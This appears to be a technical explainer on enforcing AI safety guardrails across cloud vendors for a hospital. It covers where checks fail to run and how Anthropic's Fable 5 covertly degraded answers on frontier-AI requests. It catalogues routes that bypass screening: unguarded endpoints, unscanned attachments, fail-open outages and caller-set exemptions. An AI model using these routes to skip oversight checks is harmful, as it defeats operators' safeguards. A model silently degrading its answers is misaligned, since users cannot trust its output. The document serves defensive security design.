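| Setting | Mild but unmistakable | Grave but ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, threshold "high" | Allows | Blocks |
| Amazon, strength "low" | Blocks | Allows |
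| Microsoft, threshold "low" | Blocks | Blocks |
| Amazon, strength "high" | Blocks | Blocks |

The two companies' filters give opposite results at the loosest of their three settings. No strength on Amazon's scale can block the ambiguous text and allow the plain one, because any strength that acts on low confidence also acts on high confidence. This means no setting on a confidence scale can block only the most severe content, as Psychiatry requested. Turning Amazon's filter down would let through the texts the classifier was unsure about and still block the ones it was most sure about, which could include ordinary clinical notes.

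Even within one detector, the same threshold doesn't always work for different types of data. Routero sets a default of 0.5 for Presidio but says phone numbers typically score 0.4, so the default misses most of them. LiteLLM's sample configuration uses 0.8 for credit cards and 0.6 for email addresses. A single hospital-wide threshold for "personal information" would be too strict for some types or too loose for others.

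The hospital can avoid translating by running the same classifier in the gateway for every vendor. LiteLLM can call Microsoft's and Amazon's filtering services, so the hospital could apply Microsoft's severity scale to text on its way to Claude. But Microsoft would then receive the psychiatric notes too, and the hospital would need to be allowed to share them with both companies.

A shared classifier also can't loosen a filter that the host runs. If psychiatry later moved to a model on Foundry, Microsoft's default filter would still block medium-severity notes after the gateway let them through. The hospital would have to set Foundry's filter to block only high-severity content and rely on the gateway to apply the stricter threshold to everyone else. Any program that reached that deployment directly would then get only the looser filter, so the hospital should give the deployment's key only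 to the gateway.

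## Required checks that do not run

If the hospital keeps every vendor's key in its gateway, all its programs have to send their requests through the gateway, but some requests can still miss a check. For example, the filter may not read attachments, or it may be down.

A precedence rule can't help when a required check doesn't run, because it only determines how strict the check is when it does run. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the harmful requests it checks, but a fifth of all harmful requests arrive as scanned letters, which it doesn't check. It then catches 72% of all harmful requests. A filter that caught 99% of the harmful requests it checked would raise this to about 79%. Running the old filter on the letters too would raise it to 90%, if it worked equally well on them.

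### Complete mediation and the reference monitor

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing secure computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One of them, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object, including during startup, fault recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, since the permission may have changed.

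Three years earlier, Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, had described a component that would do this for the US Air Force. The reference monitor compares everything a running program tries to use with what its user is allowed to use. Anderson set three conditions for any mechanism that does this job:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs every time.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test, so that they can be sure it is correct.

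The first condition covers much of what a floor needs, since a lower-level party mustn't be able to weaken the group's policy. But a floor also depends on the second. Let K be the set of requests that the combined policy would block, and let M be the set of requests on which the host runs the checks. The host actually blocks only

K ∩ M

"Most restrictive wins" stops a project from shrinking K. It does nothing to enlarge M.

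Anderson complained that computers of the time checked users' programs but usually suspended the checks for the operating system, even when it was acting on a user's behalf. Similarly, a filter that scans only the user's question doesn't check an AI agent's tool calls.

No safety classifier meets the third condition. Anderson thought that operating systems of 100,000 instructions were already too large to validate, and nobody can verify a neural network by reading it. But the code that sends each request to the classifier and acts on the verdict can be small. A host could therefore show that it scans every request, though not that every verdict is right.

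### Inputs that a check doesn't cover

The hospital uses Gemini to read scanned letters. If the letters are PDFs, Model Armor won't screen them, because its built-in connection to Gemini doesn't support prompts or responses that contain documents or uploaded files. Google Cloud tells customers to screen documents by calling Model Armor directly. It is unclear whether the connection still screens a question typed alongside an uploaded letter, so the hospital should test that too.

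On Microsoft Foundry, chats that include images get the default guardrail, which may be less strict than the one specified in the request. Suppose the children's ward specifies a guardrail that blocks self-harm content of low severity or higher. If a child attaches a drawing, a default that blocks only medium severity or higher would let low-severity self-harm content through.

Some gaps hardly matter. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the company's filters don't cover audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. A psychiatrist who dictates a note therefore gets an unfiltered transcript, which is what the psychiatrist wants. If the program then sends the transcript to a text model, the usual filter runs.

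A tenant can also create a gap in its own configuration. In an example from WSO2, which makes gateway software, the gateway sends only the last message of a conversation to a Bedrock guardrail. Like Bedrock's input tags, this avoids repeated checking, but a patient's record inserted as an earlier message would go unchecked.

### Endpoints, methods and regions

Amazon Bedrock has two endpoints (web addresses to which programs send requests) for running models. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* lists guardrails as available on "bedrock-runtime" but not on "bedrock-mantle". AWS recommends "bedrock-runtime" for new applications, but only "bedrock-mantle" offers built-in web search and background tasks, and some models are available only there. A developer could choose "bedrock-mantle" for one of these reasons without knowing that it lacks guardrails.

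AWS says central enforcement covers every model call on Bedrock, but this conflicts with the list of endpoints. It is unclear whether a call to bedrock-mantle would fail or run without the organisation's guardrail. The hospital's security team should test this with a sample that the guardrail is known to block. Until then, the team should reserve bedrock-mantle for programs that need it and check their text in the gateway.

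Google's floor settings similarly apply only to calls that use the generateContent method. LiteLLM's pass-through endpoints also give requests a second route with fewer checks, because they run no guardrails unless an administrator turns them on.

Required checks can also be missing in some regions. Bedrock's account-level enforcement, like its organisation-level policy, covers only the regions where an administrator sets it up. On Google's cloud, a request fails if the region lacks the template it names, but continues without screening if the region lacks Model Armor altogether. A hospital that expanded into a region without Model Armor might therefore send unscreened requests without getting an error.

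Microsoft's groundedness check, which looks for claims that the source documents don't support, works in only four regions and only on streamed responses. A developer who turned off streaming to simplify the code would also lose the check.

### Outages and configuration mistakes

A check fails open if requests go through when it can't run, and fails closed if the host refuses them. The three hosts do both, depending on what has gone wrong:

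| Problem | Host | What happens to requests |
|---|---|---|
| The filter is down or too slow | Microsoft | They go through unfiltered, with an error marker in the response |
| Model Armor is unreachable or has an internal error | Google | They go through unscreened |
| The request names a guardrail that doesn't exist | Microsoft | They fail |
| The caller lacks permission to use the enforced guardrail | AWS | They fail |
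| The central policy contains a wrong guardrail identifier | AWS | They fail |
| The policies for an account combine into an invalid one | AWS | They run under the last valid policy |

In these cases, Microsoft and Google let requests through during outages, while configuration mistakes mostly cause refusals. This makes some sense, because an outage usually ends without the tenant doing anything, whereas a mistake lasts until somebody fixes it. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that people quickly notice a mechanism that wrongly refuses access, but may not notice one that wrongly allows it.

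During an outage on Foundry, a request that goes through unfiltered still returns a success code. The only sign is a message in the filter results that reads "The contents are not filtered", which Microsoft advises developers to look for. A program that finds this message can discard the answer, which makes the check fail closed, but the tenant then depends on every developer to write that code.

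On Bedrock, every role that calls a model also needs permission to use the central guardrail, so it is easy to miss one. AWS's *Using resource-based policies for guardrails* strongly recommends testing this permission from the affected accounts and identities before turning on enforcement. Without that test, a missing permission could shut down the hospital's applications.

In its April 2026 announcement, AWS warned that a wrong guardrail identifier could lead to "non-enforcement of safeguards" and to models that customers can't use. AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies* warns only that all Bedrock calls across the target organisation will fail. The two warnings are compatible, because skipping the guardrail does no harm if the model never answers.

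AWS's *About invalid effective policy alerts* is harder to reconcile with either warning. It says that when the policies for an account combine into one that breaks AWS's rules, the account keeps the last valid version and gets no updates until somebody fixes every error. Its example is a backup policy with nine rules from the organisation and two from an account, which exceeds the limit of ten. The best-practices page tells administrators to watch for these alerts to catch wrong identifiers, but it says that a wrong identifier will make calls fail, not that the account will keep its old policy. Perhaps AWS detects some wrong identifiers when it validates the policy and others only when a call arrives.

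An old policy is easy to overlook because everything seems to work. Suppose the hospital group moves all its accounts to a stricter guardrail, but a mistake in a policy attached to psychiatry's account makes the combined policy invalid. Psychiatry would keep the old guardrail while every other account got the new one. Its requests would still succeed, and its responses would show that a guardrail had run. AWS raises an alert, as a banner in its console and an entry in its activity log, so the security team needs to make sure somebody receives it. Saltzer and Schroeder warned of a similar danger in reusing old results.

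### The cost of failing open and failing closed

If a check is available 99.9% of the time and a service handles ten million requests a day, an average of 10,000 requests a day arrive when the check can't run. The model answers these requests unscreened if the check fails open, and the host refuses them if it fails closed.

The better choice depends on what those requests contain. Suppose, as before, that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a working check catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Of the 10,000 requests, about 10 are harmful. Failing open lets through about nine that the check would have caught, which adds about 1% to the 1,000 or so harmful requests it misses every day. Failing closed refuses almost 10,000 harmless requests, which adds about 10% to the 100,000 or so that the check wrongly blocks every day.

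But the two mistakes rarely cost the same. Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, h the cost of answering a harmful one, and c the cost of refusing a harmless one. Failing closed is better on average if

h / c > (1 − p) / p

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, failing closed (refusing when the check does not run) is justified only if a harmful answer is at least 999 times as bad as a mistaken refusal. That may well be true of help with a biological weapon, but probably not of an insult. For the hospital's patient-data check, if 80% of clinical notes contain patient data, failing closed is better even when a leak is only a little more than a quarter as bad as a mistaken refusal.

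The calculation assumes that failures are unrelated to what people send. Availability of 99.9% could mean 86 seconds of failure a day, or one outage of nearly nine hours a year. The long outage would affect about 3.65 million requests in one stretch, and people might learn the filter was down, which would raise p. If callers can influence when a check times out, failing open also lets them avoid it.

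Retrying helps with brief faults. If failures were independent, a single retry would reduce the 10,000 affected requests to about 10. Retrying would make almost no difference in the nine-hour outage, so the tenant still has to decide what happens to requests during an outage like that.

Failing closed also causes more refusals as checks accumulate. With three independent checks, each available 99.9% of the time, the host would refuse about 30,000 requests a day. A tenant that makes every check fail closed may end up with a service so unreliable that its staff look for ways around it.

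### Choosing for each check

The hospital should decide separately for each check whether it fails open or closed. The patient-data check should fail closed, because the hospital can't get the data back once a note has gone to an outside vendor. The self-harm filter on psychiatry's summaries can fail open, because the readers are clinicians who have seen the original notes.

Reversibility matters even more for agents. If an agent drafts a letter while a check is down, somebody can scan the draft later, but nobody can recall a letter the agent has already sent. The hospital could let its agents keep reading and drafting during an outage, but hold hard-to-undo actions until the check is back.

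On the patient helpline, an unfiltered reply might be dangerous to a person in distress, but a refusal leaves that person with no reply in the middle of the night. It is better to send a fixed message with a crisis number and pass the conversation to a member of staff. This has to be set up in advance, and staff have to be available.

The tenant can make these choices only if its software offers them. WSO2's gateway has a "Passthrough on Error" setting for its Bedrock guardrail, which the company's example sets to "false". According to Google, when the check cannot run, Model Armor's built-in connection to Gemini always proceeds without it. To fail closed with Gemini, a hospital could have its own gateway call Model Armor directly and refuse any request that gets no verdict. Calling Model Armor directly would also let the hospital screen the scanned letters.

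### Admission control in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, open-source software that runs programs across groups of machines called clusters, has a well-developed way to handle these choices. When someone asks to create or change something in a cluster, Kubernetes can first send the request to outside programs, called admission webhooks, which may reject or alter it. A company might use one to reject any program from an unapproved source.

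Each Kubernetes webhook has a failure policy. "Fail" makes Kubernetes refuse the request if the webhook can't be reached, and "Ignore" lets the request through. An early version used "Ignore" by default, but the current one uses "Fail". Each webhook also has a time limit, 10 seconds by default and 30 at most, after which a slow check counts as a failed one. AI hosts could offer the same two settings for every check in a guardrail, although the time limit would need to be much shorter when a person is waiting for an answer.

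Kubernetes also handles second routes. Programs can often reach the same kind of object through several versions of its interface. By default, a webhook registered for one version also receives requests made through the others, which Kubernetes first converts to the registered version. If Bedrock worked this way, a guardrail set for a model would apply whichever endpoint the program used.

A check that fails closed can block its own repair. If a webhook runs inside the cluster it protects and crashes, Kubernetes may block its replacement because the webhook isn't running to approve it. Administrators therefore often exempt the part of the cluster where the webhook runs. Kubernetes also never applies webhooks to changes in webhook configurations, so an administrator can always remove a broken webhook. A hospital whose AI checks fail closed needs a similar emergency route that only a few administrators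 can use.

These exemptions are safe only if the people they exempt can't grant them. Kubernetes lets an administrator exempt objects by their labels, but the users who create the objects can usually set those labels too. The project's documentation therefore advises selecting objects by label only for checks meant to be optional. An administrator can instead exempt a whole namespace, which is a section of the cluster. Kubernetes' standard role for running a namespace lets its holder label the objects inside but not the namespace itself, so the holder can't grant the exemption.

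Bedrock's list of excluded models passes this test because only central administrators can edit it. LiteLLM's exemptions do not, since they depend on the User-Agent header, which the calling program writes.

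## Showing which checks ran

Suppose a psychiatrist finds a patient's full name in a summary, although the group's policy is supposed to mask names. If the policy didn't cover the program that produced the summary, the security team has to change the policy. If the policy covered the program but the check never ran, the team has to find out why. If the check ran but didn't recognise the name, the team needs a better detector or a stricter threshold.

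To tell these cases apart, the team needs the settings in force at the time, which show which policy should have applied. It also needs a record from the request itself that shows which checks ran and what each one decided. A screenshot of a guardrail's settings can't replace this record, because it doesn't show that the guardrail ran. Neither can a blocked request, which shows that one check worked but reveals little about the others.

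### Looking up the effective policy

AWS's *DescribeEffectivePolicy* describes a query that returns an account's effective policy. Anyone with the right permission can run it from any account in the organisation, so psychiatry's developers could look up which guardrail the group has imposed on them. The query doesn't accept an organisational unit, so the team has to check accounts one at a time.

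The result for Bedrock identifies the guardrail and its version, but the team has to open the guardrail to see the thresholds. The query also leaves out organisation policies that limit permissions, including any the group uses to refuse Bedrock calls in regions without central enforcement. It doesn't show guardrails that an account's administrator has enforced either, but AWS has a separate query for those.

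The result includes the time of the last update, which could help the team find an account still running an old policy because its new one is invalid. That time would be earlier than the team's latest change. But the query describes only the current policy, so to investigate a request from last month, the team would need a copy saved then.

### Evidence in the response

Bedrock can return a detailed record of the guardrails that ran. AWS's *AppliedGuardrailDetails* lists fields for the guardrail's identifier, version and owner, and for whether it came from the request, the account or the organisation. If psychiatry's program specifies its own guardrail, the response should show both that guardrail and the group's. If the group's guardrail is missing, it may not have been applied to that request. All these fields are optional, so monitoring software should treat an empty one as unknown.

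Bedrock also reports what the guardrail decided. AWS's *GuardrailAssessment* groups the results by type of check. *GuardrailTraceAssessment* describes a larger record with separate results for input and output, the reason for any action, and the model's output. A team that stores this whole record may therefore store patient data that the guardrail removed from the answer.

On Foundry, the annotations for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm give the severity and whether the filter blocked the text. For personal information, they show whether Foundry detected, blocked or redacted it. But Microsoft's sample response doesn't identify the guardrail, and a request header can replace the deployment's guardrail with another. If a note rated medium for self-harm went through, the team can work out that the group's medium threshold can't have been in force. But if the note was rated safe,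 the team can't tell which threshold applied, because every threshold would have allowed it. The program should therefore log the header it sent.

LiteLLM lists the guardrails it applied in a response header. A caller can also set "include_guardrail_response" to true to get each guardrail's status, timing and number of masked items. An empty list means no guardrail ran, but streamed responses don't include the list. LiteLLM replaces any matched text with "[REDACTED]" so the record doesn't reveal what the guardrail masked.

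A guardrail listed in the header may not have scanned the whole prompt, because administrators can set LiteLLM to skip system messages or tool results. If tool results were skipped and an agent fetched psychiatric notes with a tool, the header would presumably still list the patient-data guardrail, even though it hadn't scanned the notes.

Anthropic's responses include the category of a refusal, the model that answered and a record of each attempt. The category can be empty because some refusals don't fit any of the named ones. When sticky routing sends a later message straight to the fallback model, the response lacks the usual marker for a switch, so a program has to look for the switch in the usage record.

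Anthropic advises developers to count refusals and fallback answers separately and watch the gap between them. If a program records 200 refusals and 180 fallback answers, about 20 requests seem to have gone unanswered. Including 20 answers that came through sticky routing in the fallback count would hide that gap, so the program should count them separately.

| Evidence | Policy that should have applied | Checks that ran | What they decided |
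|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's effective-policy query | The organisation's Bedrock policy | No | No |
| Bedrock's guardrail record | No | Yes, with version and origin | Yes |
| Microsoft's annotations | No | By category, without the guardrail's name | Yes |
| LiteLLM's header | No | By name | No |
| LiteLLM's detailed record | No | Yes, except for streamed responses | Yes |
| Anthropic's response fields | No | Only a classifier that refused | The refusal, usually its category, and the model that answered |

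The calling program receives all this evidence except the result of the effective-policy query. If the program saves only the model's answer, it discards the evidence. The security team sees the evidence only if the program or gateway logs it, and end users see only what the developer shows them.

### Trial modes

A trial mode lets a team see what a check would block before the check affects anyone. Teams can use Microsoft's annotate mode, AWS's detect mode, Google's inspect-only mode and LiteLLM's logging-only mode for this.

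If a logging-only scan flags a prompt or fails, LiteLLM by default doesn't scan the response. For flagged prompts, this helps predict what enforcement would do, since enforcement would have stopped the model from answering. But it makes the output filter harder to test, because the skipped responses are probably the ones most likely to contain something harmful. An administrator can turn on a setting that scans them too.

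A trial can't show how people will react to being blocked. If a filter blocks a psychiatrist's note, the psychiatrist may reword it and try again, and an agent may retry many times. The filter can therefore block more requests in use than its trial suggested.

Small trials also miss rare mistakes. Suppose the hospital tries a filter on 3,000 harmless notes and it wrongly flags none. If the true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the trial can't confidently rule out a rate just below 0.1%. At 10,000 notes a day, that rate would mean about ten mistaken blocks daily.

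### Proving that no request can skip the guardrail

Automated policy analysis can reveal an opt-out that nobody has used, which trials and logs can't. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer and the analyser for Cedar translate access policies into logical formulas, then use a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The solver can cover all possible requests without trying each one. If it proves that no values make a formula true, the policies can't allow any request of the kind that formula describes.

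The hospital's security team might ask: "Can any caller in this project reach a model without the group's guardrail?" For a request r, let A(r) mean that the policies allow it, M(r) that it calls a model, and G(r) that it names the group's guardrail. The solver looks for a request that satisfies

A(r) ∧ M(r) ∧ ¬G(r)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

Suppose the project has two programs on Bedrock. One IAM policy lets both call models if they name the group's guardrail. An older policy, left over from a pilot, lets the billing program call models without any condition. Together, the two policies give these results:

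| Guardrail in the request | Summary program | Billing program |
|---|---|---|
| The group's | Allowed | Allowed |
| Psychiatry's | Refused | Allowed |
| None | Refused | Allowed |

The solver would find the two cases in which the billing program can call a model without the group's guardrail. The team could delete the old policy or add an explicit deny for every model call whose guardrail is not the group's. IAM treats a "not equal" condition as met when the field is missing, so the deny also covers requests that name no guardrail. With the deny in place, the formula has no solution, and adding another permissive policy later wouldn't create one. A similar rule in Cedar would have to test for the missing field, because reading a missing field causes an error and Cedar skips a forbid policy that causes an error.

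Access Analyzer can make this check by comparing a policy with a reference policy, written by the team, that allows model calls only with the group's guardrail. The tool reports whether the policy allows anything more than the reference does, and a team can run it before deploying each change. Because it compares individual policy documents, it would flag the old pilot policy even if a separate deny had made that policy harmless. Cedar's analyser can compare whole sets of policies. Cutler and colleagues designed Cedar so that its policies translate exactly into formulas a solver can decide.

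The proof covers only what the team put into the formula. If a request names the group's guardrail but tags only one sentence for checking, G(r) is true even though most of the text goes unchecked. A program with another vendor's key can avoid AWS entirely. For LiteLLM, the team would first have to find out which of the two documented rules for removing a guardrail is correct, because a proof based on the wrong rule would be worthless.

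A proof that the guardrail always runs also doesn't show that its classifier judges well, because there is no exact definition of "encourages self-harm" for a solver to use. An analyser could treat the classifier's score as an unknown number and prove that the system refuses every request scoring above 0.2, but not that every dangerous request will score that high. To find out how many do, the team has to test the classifier on examples with known answers.

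### Fable 5's hidden safeguards

Tenants can't analyse a vendor's own checks this way, so they depend on what the vendor tells them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a safeguard that would leave no sign in the response.

A safeguard in Anthropic's Claude Fable applied to requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Anthropic disclosed it in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document, and later rewrote the passage. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording. Anthropic would make Fable's answers to these requests less useful by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or slightly retraining it. Fable would not refuse the requests or switch to another model. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about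 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company restricted this work because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but it wanted to stop people who would ignore the terms. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson also cited national security, giving the example of foreign adversaries using Claude to optimise their chips.

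Anthropic hid the safeguard for a different reason. People can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. The company thought a hidden one could be ready sooner, target fewer requests and cause very few false positives.

Developers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could no longer trust the model in his own field. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI". He also asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it did for biology and cybersecurity. Other critics worried about academic research, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A researcher measuring Fable's ability to do AI research could have mistaken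 the safeguard's effect for a weakness in the model.

Some critics objected to the restriction itself. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quoted Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while holding others back. Telling users about the restriction wouldn't answer that objection.

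Late on June 10, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. In its apps, flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 and the user would be notified. API callers would get a refusal with a reason. Lambert credited the company with acting quickly but said the change hadn't fully repaired trust. Willison welcomed the change in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), though he wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

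Anthropic warned that making Fable 5's safeguards visible would also make them easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives while it improved its classifiers. The forum user frb1 reproduced the company's full statement in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*.

It is hard to tell how large this problem was. By September, Anthropic was measuring low volumes of false positives in this category, but most flags could still have been wrong. For example, if a classifier flags 500 requests in a million and 300 of them are harmless, 60% of its flags are wrong, but they affect only 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports large reductions in false positives for biology and cybersecurity but gives no figure for AI development.

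### Telling callers without helping them probe

A visible refusal helps an honest developer rephrase a request, appeal or choose another model. Someone trying to get around the safeguard also learns from it that an attempt has failed. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that this makes evasion much easier and forces the vendor to block more harmless requests. He still thought hiding the safeguard was worse, because people who never triggered it would start to suspect every odd answer.

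In his hypothetical example, the hidden safeguard would affect about 300 of a million requests. A visible one that triggered ten times as often would affect 3,000, but Opus 4.8 would still answer them. If people worried about hidden interference in 3% of requests, however, that would be 30,000 requests. The 3% is a guess, but the argument is persuasive because a developer who gets a poor answer can't rule out the safeguard as the cause.

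Mowshowitz also pointed out that every vendor's training suppresses some answers in ways users can't see. But trained behaviour is part of the model that outside researchers test. Anthropic's safeguard changed the model only when a request seemed to concern frontier AI development, so tests on other subjects would have missed it.

The conflict is milder for a tenant's own guardrail. The hospital's developers need to know why a note failed, and their server can keep the scores and categories from patients. A vendor can't separate its audiences as easily, because the developer who receives the explanation may be the person the check is meant to stop. Anthropic's response fields seem a reasonable compromise because they usually give a broad category but not the classifier's score or the words that triggered it.

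Anthropic also charges for refusals in the AI-development category to discourage large-scale probing. At Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text), 10,000 refused prompts of 412 tokens each would cost about $41. That would hardly deter a well-funded company, though prompts containing a lot of code would cost much more. Honest developers also pay when their requests are refused by mistake, which gives Anthropic another reason to keep false positives rare. Anthropic asks API users to report these mistakes through an appeal form, which they can do only because the refusals are now visible.

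## Who answers for the checks, and who should set them

Anthropic's appeal form is open to API customers because the customer is usually the only party Anthropic can identify. Anthropic receives an account and a key, but not the name of the person who typed the prompt. If it suspects misuse, it can hold only the customer responsible unless the customer tells it which requests came from the same person.

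### Safety identifiers

A program can send OpenAI a safety identifier, a string that stands for one end user, with each of that person's requests. OpenAI can then suspend that user over suspicious cybersecurity traffic, rather than the whole organisation.

Suppose 2,000 people at the hospital group use AI, and each has a one in 10,000 chance per month of causing a mistaken suspension. Without identifiers, the whole group has about an 18% chance of losing access in a given month (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰). With identifiers, one person would lose access about every five months.

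OpenAI recommends identifiers but doesn't require them. Its *Safety best practices* also advises tenants to make their users register and log in, and to hash each username or email address so that the identifier doesn't reveal who the person is. OpenAI's sample code uses the identifier "user_123456", and a developer who copied it unchanged would make all the hospital's users look like one person.

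The tenant still has to deal with the user, because OpenAI asks tenants to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. The whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations, even if it sends identifiers. OpenAI may also block identifiers over risky biology or chemistry activity, and it can't currently unblock one. If the nurses on a ward share a login and one of them asks many questions about poisons, all of them could lose access. Giving the ward a new identifier would restore access but look like the evasion OpenAI asks tenants to prevent. The hospital should give each nurse a separate identifier from the start.

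A program has to send the identifier separately to each of OpenAI's APIs, so it is easy to forget one. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a gateway that can help by forwarding one identifier to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, and keeping it when a request falls back to another vendor. But if the program also sets an identifier for a particular vendor, that one takes precedence, so the same nurse could appear under two identifiers.

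### Why monitoring needs stored data

An identifier helps a vendor find patterns only if the vendor can compare requests over time. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Customers can apply for zero data retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts or responses after processing a request. Customers who get it become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies.

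OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains why this makes misuse harder to find. Each request can look harmless by itself, even when someone is repeatedly probing the safeguards, coordinating several accounts or disguising a threat as routine research, or when an agent keeps working after being told to stop.

Suppose 1% of ordinary requests contain a borderline question about toxins. One such question tells us very little. But if requests were independent, the chance of an ordinary user asking at least five such questions in 20 requests would be about one in 730,000. A system that discards each request before reading the next can't keep this count. The count can also mislead, because a hospital's poison specialist might ask 20 such questions in a morning.

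OpenAI also blocks individual requests from organisations with zero data retention, probably because it can't review the text later. The error can arrive partway through a streamed answer. OpenAI can alert a project to, for example, a possibly unintended data transfer, but it leaves the reason blank for zero-retention requests. If psychiatry had also banned the hospital from storing prompts, nobody would have the text needed for an appeal.

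Anthropic decided to require data retention for its strongest models. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, it required 30 days' retention on every cloud, even for customers who had zero retention on older models. On Bedrock, AWS blocked requests to Fable 5 unless the customer had set its account to share data with the model's provider.

Some enterprise customers were deterred, according to The Stack. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise the company offered in September. The customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud storage, where Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send any flags to the customer's staff. No Anthropic employee has to read the text. Anthropic also wanted the stored data to help it detect stolen credentials, since a thief's requests may look unusual only when compared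 with the owner's.

OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August. At the time, it was testing the system with early customers, while Anthropic still required its own logs (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026).

| Arrangement | Where the content is stored | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, zero data retention | OpenAI stores none | OpenAI's automated checks, one request at a time |
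| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | Automated checks across requests, then the customer. OpenAI gets the category and severity |
| OpenAI, "Safety Retention" | OpenAI keeps content its classifiers flag | OpenAI's staff may read it |
| Anthropic, default for its strongest models | Anthropic, for at least 30 days | Automated systems by default |
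| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's own cloud, if it chooses | Automated systems, then the customer's staff |

Vendors grant zero data retention and can withdraw it. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw it from particular customers for a given model, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI also keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, whatever the customer's settings.

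As of November 2026, Anthropic was letting eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention until its new system was ready. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the real-time classifiers and account enforcement still apply to these customers. Without that temporary arrangement, zero retention isn't available in any workspace that can reach the Fable models. By that wording, the hospital could lose zero retention for older Claude models by enabling Fable in the same workspace, so psychiatry should have its own workspace.

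Customers that have signed OpenAI's healthcare addendum can process health information on eligible endpoints even under "Safety Retention", so handling patient data doesn't always require zero retention. But the addendum doesn't cover live web search, so a developer who adds search to the assistant could take patient data outside the agreement.

### Legal duties

The EU AI Act gives different duties to providers, who develop an AI system or model and put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use a system in their work. Since August 2, 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and give information to companies that build on them. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later.

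A hospital is usually a deployer. Under Article 26, deployers of "high-risk" systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Under the original text, most high-risk duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until December 2027 or later. A hospital should check the amended text for the date that applies to it.

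Under Article 25, a customer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The Act lists emergency patient triage as high-risk, so the hospital could become a provider if it turned its note summariser into a tool that ranks emergency patients. Moving the summariser's self-harm threshold from medium to high wouldn't by itself make the hospital a provider. Switching off a safety check inside a triage system might count as a substantial modification, if the provider hadn't planned for the change and it affected the system's compliance.

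A customer who modifies a model can also become the provider of the modified version. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the usual threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original. Changing a guardrail involves no training, so it falls far below that threshold.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both put their main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A hospital that only buys access to a model has no such duties.

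None of these laws settles who may switch off a check on a single request. SB 53 comes closest for some vendor checks, because it penalises a large developer that breaks its own published framework. If a vendor's framework promised to screen every request for biological weapons, the vendor would risk a penalty by letting a tenant waive the screening. But the vendor writes the framework, so it decides which checks the law requires it to keep.

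### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government customer can try to change a vendor's terms by means that no hospital has. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes such an attempt with Anthropic. In fall 2025, the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

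Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept, and it refused on February 26.

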